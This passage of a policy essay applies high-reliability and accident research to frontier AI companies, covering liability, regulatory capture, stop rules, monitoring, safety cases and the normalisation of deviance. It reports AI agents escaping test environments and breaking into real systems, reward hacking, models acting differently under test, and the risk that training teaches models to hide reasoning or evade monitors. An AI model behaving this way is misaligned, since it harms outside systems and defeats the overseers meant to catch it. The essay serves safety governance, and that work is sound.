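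American law limits what nuclear operators must pay after an accident, and Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar limit if they earn a safety certificate. The limit would give developers a reason to accept inspection. It would also weaken the threat of damages further, so the certificate would have to be strict enough to make up for that. The European Commission abandoned its proposal for an AI liability directive in early 2025.

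Australia is considering criminal law as well. Its review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not need to prove that any senior executive knew, which was the hardest part of Perrow's test. But as Information Age describes it, the offence would apply to the company, so shareholders would pay the fine and the executive who made the decision might lose nothing.

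AI law could hold individual executives to account in the way financial law does. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to personally certify their companies' accounts, and those who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison. An AI equivalent would require a named executive to sign a record of each serious incident, with the date the company learned of it and the reason for any delay in telling the victims. Investigators of the Medicare case would then know who decided to wait. But the threat of prosecution might make executives more cautious about what they put in writing, so the law would have to penalise leaving an incident out of the record as well as lying about it.

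### Would the companies control their regulators?

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome compulsory incident reporting. This is better than opposition, but it is weak evidence of how strict the rules will be. Reporting is less of a burden for large developers than many other duties would be, and a company that helps write a rule can shape its definitions. The companies' positions on heavy fines, unannounced inspections and a regulator with the power to stop a training run would be more revealing.

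New York's law gives some support to Perrow's worry about capture. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before it became law, the governor negotiated these limits down to $1 million and $3 million, which is very little for a company that spends half a million dollars a day on one review. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the final law. A political fund whose backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against one of the law's sponsors, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. But the industry was divided, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation.

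Perrow also objected to federal laws that override stricter state ones. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force succeeds, the voluntary accord could become the main American safeguard.

In Australia the conflict of interest is inside the government. The AI Safety Institute, which would run the independent tests, is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. At the inquiry where they discussed the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic also argued that looser copyright rules would bring investment in Australian data centres. Security agencies also wanted the companies to train models in the country, so that the government would gain influence over them. A government that hopes to attract an industry may hesitate to punish it, as Japan's did when the ministry promoting nuclear power also housed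 the safety agency.

Officials may also have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet. In September the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the break-in without mutual agreement. He may have wanted time to repair the website first, which would be sensible. But an agency whose security has failed shares the company's interest in secrecy, so a reporting law should require the company to notify an independent regulator as well as the victim.

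The regulator will also need people who can understand what the companies show them. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the government's plan by asking where those people would come from. AI companies employ many of the best candidates and can pay them far more. The regulator could raise the money by charging developers a fee, but fees alone would not make it independent. The NRC collected most of its budget from the nuclear industry when Senator Domenici threatened to cut that budget. The threat worked because Congress still decided how much the agency could spend.

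## What would high-reliability practice require of AI companies?

A company's own staff can sometimes prevent an accident that regulators and courts would usually learn of only afterwards. High-reliability practice would require an AI company to let its staff stop a training run, to investigate small failures thoroughly and to tell its rivals about near misses. OpenAI and Anthropic now describe many such practices, and they introduced or tightened many of them in 2026, when their models were breaking into other organisations' computers. But neither company has the long experience with stable, well-understood machinery that helped aircraft carrier crews become reliable.

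### Who proposed it

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) draws three lessons for AI from the Berkeley research. First, a human organisation deploys every AI system, so in high-risk uses the people and the software together must be highly reliable. Second, AI systems should watch for near misses, combine several different models in case one is badly wrong, and pass problems to whoever can best handle them. Third, software should monitor the staff for overconfidence or complacency, and halt operations when it finds either.

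Dietterich's other lesson was that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become highly reliable. When the South Wales police tried face recognition at 15 public events, they caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the alarms were wrong. A police force can cope with that if someone checks every alarm before acting. Dietterich doubted that any organisation could safely put the same software in body cameras, because an officer facing an armed suspect cannot make that check.

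That limit on deployment is still good advice. Combining models protects less than he hoped, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Software with the power to halt people's work would also have to be more trustworthy than the agents AI companies were testing in 2026.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, applies the same research to the companies that build the most capable models. It recommends that each company have a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, and that developers show a model is safe before going ahead with it, rather than leaving critics to prove it dangerous.

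More recent proposals focus more on how companies behave under pressure. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is too new for older safety research to apply. They argue that somebody knew about the hazard before most great disasters, and that organisations failed to act for social and economic reasons. They recommend senior safety posts and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who keep looking for what could go wrong. After leaving OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports, David Robinson called for the redundancy and slow planning of a nuclear plant or a busy airport. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he thought OpenAI was moving from launch to launch without enough care.

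### Turning the five principles into rules

Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles mostly describe attitudes, which outsiders cannot easily inspect. For each principle, the table gives a practice that would leave records. These practices are inferences from the principles, though companies already partly follow some of them.

| Principle | Practice at an AI company | Records an inspector could ask for |
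| --- | --- | --- |
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff report every case in which a model gets past a restriction, and the company shares these near misses with other developers | When staff noticed each case, and when they told others |
| Reluctance to simplify | Someone outside the responsible team investigates each serious alarm | Dismissed alarms, with a second opinion on a sample of them |
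| Sensitivity to operations | People on duty can see what every agent is doing, including in tests run by contractors | The time between an agent's action and the first alert |
| Commitment to resilience | The company rehearses shutdowns without warning most of its staff | Results of timed drills, including failed ones |
| Deference to expertise | Any employee can stop a training run or test without a manager's approval | Past stops, and how managers treated the people who ordered them |

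### Stopping a training run

An AI company can follow the last rule more easily than a navy can. When a sailor stops flight operations, aircraft overhead may be running out of fuel. Stopping a training run unnecessarily mainly wastes time and leaves chips idle.

In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule that comes fairly close. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. People who want to continue therefore have to justify it. But the decision still belongs to particular teams, while on an aircraft carrier even the most junior sailor can call a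 halt.

It also might not have stopped the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The June alarm in that test was real, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A rule that only requires staff to check whether an alarm is false would miss this kind of mistake. Staff should also have to explain why a model is breaking a restriction before they let it continue.

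OpenAI's monitoring worked much better in September than in July, when the company noticed the attack on Hugging Face only six days after it ended. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. These figures come from OpenAI.

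OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is part of the computing system that all research projects share, so it works even if a researcher forgot to add an off switch.

If an alert took 15 minutes, a person began work three minutes later and the team used its full 30 minutes to decide, the model would stop within about 49 minutes. The July agents needed nearly 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face, so a response that quick could have prevented most of the damage. OpenAI also replayed its records of the July attack through the new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But the engineers already knew what the attack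 looked like, so a surprise drill with an unfamiliar problem would be a better test. It would also show whether tired staff press the button at night.

The September breach also shows that conduct can differ from policy. OpenAI had said in August that it was tightening the isolation of its research systems, but a configuration error let a model out a month later. Monitoring limited the harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that it is responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, and that teams of the company's strongest models now continually try to escape so that engineers can find gaps in containment.

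### Small failures and dismissed alarms

Anthropic acted on small failures well before its models' break-ins became public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. These were signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing what its trainers wanted. Discarding expensive work over such minor signs, when nobody had been harmed, is a good example of preoccupation with failure.

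By spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of those in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions each team had to meet before its members could return to their old jobs.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar response. When employees tried a model that could work for long periods, it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests and improved its monitoring before allowing limited use again.

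Both companies rely on people to take alarms seriously, which gets harder as the number of alarms grows. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent tasks a day, and ten of them are dangerous. If it catches nine of them and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand, staff will receive about 1,009 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred will be real. Staff will nearly always be right to dismiss an alarm, and may gradually stop looking closely. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks, so those tasks stayed in use longer. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

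Anthropic's checks were weakest in its tests of finished models. It watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It also admitted relying largely on a single layer of defence, the settings meant to keep a test environment closed.

Extra layers can still fail together from a common cause, which engineers call a common-mode failure. If three independent layers each miss one escape attempt in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if 20 attempts in a thousand use a method that defeats every layer, at least those 20 will succeed. An inspector should therefore ask what could defeat all the layers at once, as well as how many there are.

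A company may also fail to apply a safeguard everywhere it is needed. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left these filters off in its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report, which counts in its favour. But for those eleven months, an outsider who read only the company's safety policy would have misunderstood how the company operated.

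Independent ratings of AI companies have the same difficulty. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2025, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company received better than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control. The expert graders relied mainly on published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. That is a reasonable way to compare policies, but it could not have revealed that a company had left a filter off or a test environment open.

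### Did the companies learn from one another?

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had got into real computer systems during evaluations. An outside organisation was running the tests for Anthropic and had left internet access open by mistake. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

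In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar noted that the earliest of the three incidents had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack by its own agents. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company would otherwise have found the incidents.

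The episode is evidence both for and against the companies. Anthropic learned from a rival's accident within days, much faster than the nuclear industry, whose warning about the stuck valve failed to reach Three Mile Island. But Anthropic learned from a public disclosure after a serious attack. Some of OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet by 26 May. If OpenAI had told other developers then, Anthropic could have started its search eight weeks earlier. That would have been too late to prevent the April incident, but it might have exposed the open connection sooner.

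The companies have since shared more detail. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on what OpenAI had published about the July attack. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic sells behaved nearly as badly. Anthropic ran the experiment itself and only in simulation, but the result gives other developers a specific cause to look for.

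Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Testers should normally keep the test environment disconnected from the internet and check this before every evaluation. They should also tell the model what it may not do, monitor it throughout and make sure that each task is possible. The last rule addresses a problem OpenAI saw in July, when agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass.

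A permanent system for sharing near misses would not depend on one company choosing to publish. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The planned body would set rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of later reporting.

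The nearest precedent is the nuclear industry's institute, INPO, but every American operator was a member and the NRC backed it. The three AI companies plan to start without government oversight, and the organisers do not expect Meta to be covered at first. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Sharing incident reports among three companies would still help, because a warning is useful to whoever receives it, but enforcing a standard is harder when a large competitor can stay outside.

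### Proving that a model is safe enough

Companies in nuclear power and other hazardous industries often have to produce a safety case before they can operate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An engineer can check what evidence supports each step of the argument.

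On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases that cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend records that nobody can alter and a monitor that automatically pauses a dangerous run. They also advise developers to hide a model's written reasoning from the software that scores its work, because training may otherwise teach the model to leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

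By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. The blogger thezvi had judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the September plan might not be enough, but would be far better than existing practice if the company fully carried it out.

Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* why AI developers cannot simply copy aviation's standard of proof. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence through flight testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Designers instead estimate the rate largely from the known failure rates of parts and the ways those parts can fail together. AI developers lack well-defined failure modes and long records of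 failure rates, and their models keep changing.

Testing alone supports only modest claims about a model's safety. If a model completes 10,000 independent tests without a dangerous action, its developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about three in 10,000. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day could take 300 dangerous actions in that time. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

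Navaie also checked ten papers on AI alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. Nine discussed remaining risks or limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was tiny and he classified the papers alone, so the result is only a rough indication, but it suggests that safety cases may rest on research that nobody outside the original team has confirmed.

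### Do the conditions hold for AI?

In 2023 people working on AI safety debated online whether practices from aviation and medicine would help AI companies. Sceptics argued that checklists work in those fields because people understand the work well and see quickly when something goes wrong. AI research is less predictable, so they expected expensive procedures that didn't suit the work to become rituals that staff learned to work around. Even some of the sceptics thought AI companies should copy the practice of letting staff report mistakes without being punished. Another participant thought the designers of computer chips and self-driving cars were a better example to follow, because they often have a separate and larger team whose job is to find faults before release.

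Checklists are well suited to preventing errors in the routine parts of AI research, however strange the model is. The sceptics were right that no checklist can cover everything a new model might do, but checking that a test environment had no internet connection would probably have prevented the incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July.

Understanding the machine is a harder condition to meet, because nobody can have a veteran boiler operator's experience with a model that is a few weeks old. In one of those incidents, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that its planned action would be an attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic has not fully established how much its models knew or whether they disregarded signs that the systems were real.

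Unlike a valve under inspection, a model can also pick up clues that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. Navaie points out that a pass may then be a sign of deception. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour as severe as that in its cybersecurity incidents. It has added tests, including one with a task that the model cannot solve within the rules. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists a study of why agents act differently in tests and in real use. Until this research succeeds, a company needs to watch models in use as carefully as in tests.

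Frequent model changes make it harder for AI companies to learn from experience. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had planned to release its successor in October. Cincinnati Children's took about four years to cut its rate of serious safety events by two-thirds. A company that replaced its main model every four months would go through twelve models in that time. Lessons about stopping runs or reporting mistakes would carry over from one model to the next, but knowledge of how a particular model behaves might not. Aircraft carrier crews also change constantly, but the ship and its aircraft change much more slowly.

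Competition is a problem mainly because safety work takes time and money. Airlines compete too, but they must all follow the same minimum safety rules. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also says it paused its most capable models despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. The pause and the delay show that AI companies can accept some delays voluntarily, but not how long a company would keep doing so if it began losing customers to a less careful rival.

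### Can a company follow every procedure and still fail?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that it can. They take their main idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but the shuttle kept returning safely, so people came to accept the damage. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them after a formal discussion, and seven astronauts died.

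Barkett and colleagues describe four ways that an organisation can drift like this. Under pressure to produce, people who urge caution have to prove that something is dangerous. People take a run of successes as proof of safety. Warnings get stuck between departments. Outside inspectors gradually come to rely on the company they inspect.

Their example of weak inspection is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing had added software that pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions. During development, the company gave this software more power and let it depend on a single sensor. An assessment found each change acceptable, but Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf, and nobody independent checked the combined result of the changes.

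Barkett and colleagues find all four conditions at AI companies, which write many of their own safety standards and judge whether they have met them. To counter this, the researchers want safety staff to be able to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They want managers to answer safety objections in writing, and companies to produce new evidence for each generation of models. They also want an independent body to investigate accidents and publish its findings, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does.

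Like Perrow, Barkett and colleagues worked backwards from famous disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They also concede that revised safety policies and researchers' departures are consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell drift from learning. A learning company's policy changes should follow new information about safety, while a drifting company's should follow moves by its competitors and become more permissive. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. In February 2026 it made its pledge to pause depend partly on its lead over competitors, but in August it tightened its testing rules in response to accidents. Two changes are too few to establish a trend, but regulators could apply the same test to every policy revision by the large developers.

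Adopting some of these practices should reduce ordinary errors even if companies cannot become fully reliable. Closing a connection can help whatever the company's culture, just as a better catheter procedure can in a hospital. The practices might also help prevent larger accidents. Anthropic's experiment suggests that learning to cheat on training tasks can make a model willing to attack other systems. If so, small and large failures share a cause, and removing faulty tasks would help prevent both, unlike handrails at a refinery, which prevent falls but not explosions.

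That benefit depends on how the company removes the cheating. Repairing a faulty task removes the opportunity to cheat, but punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. The number of recorded failures would then fall while the danger stayed the same or grew. Anthropic says it designed its new training monitor to avoid encouraging such evasion. A company could check for evasion by keeping a second monitor out of training and comparing what the two detect.
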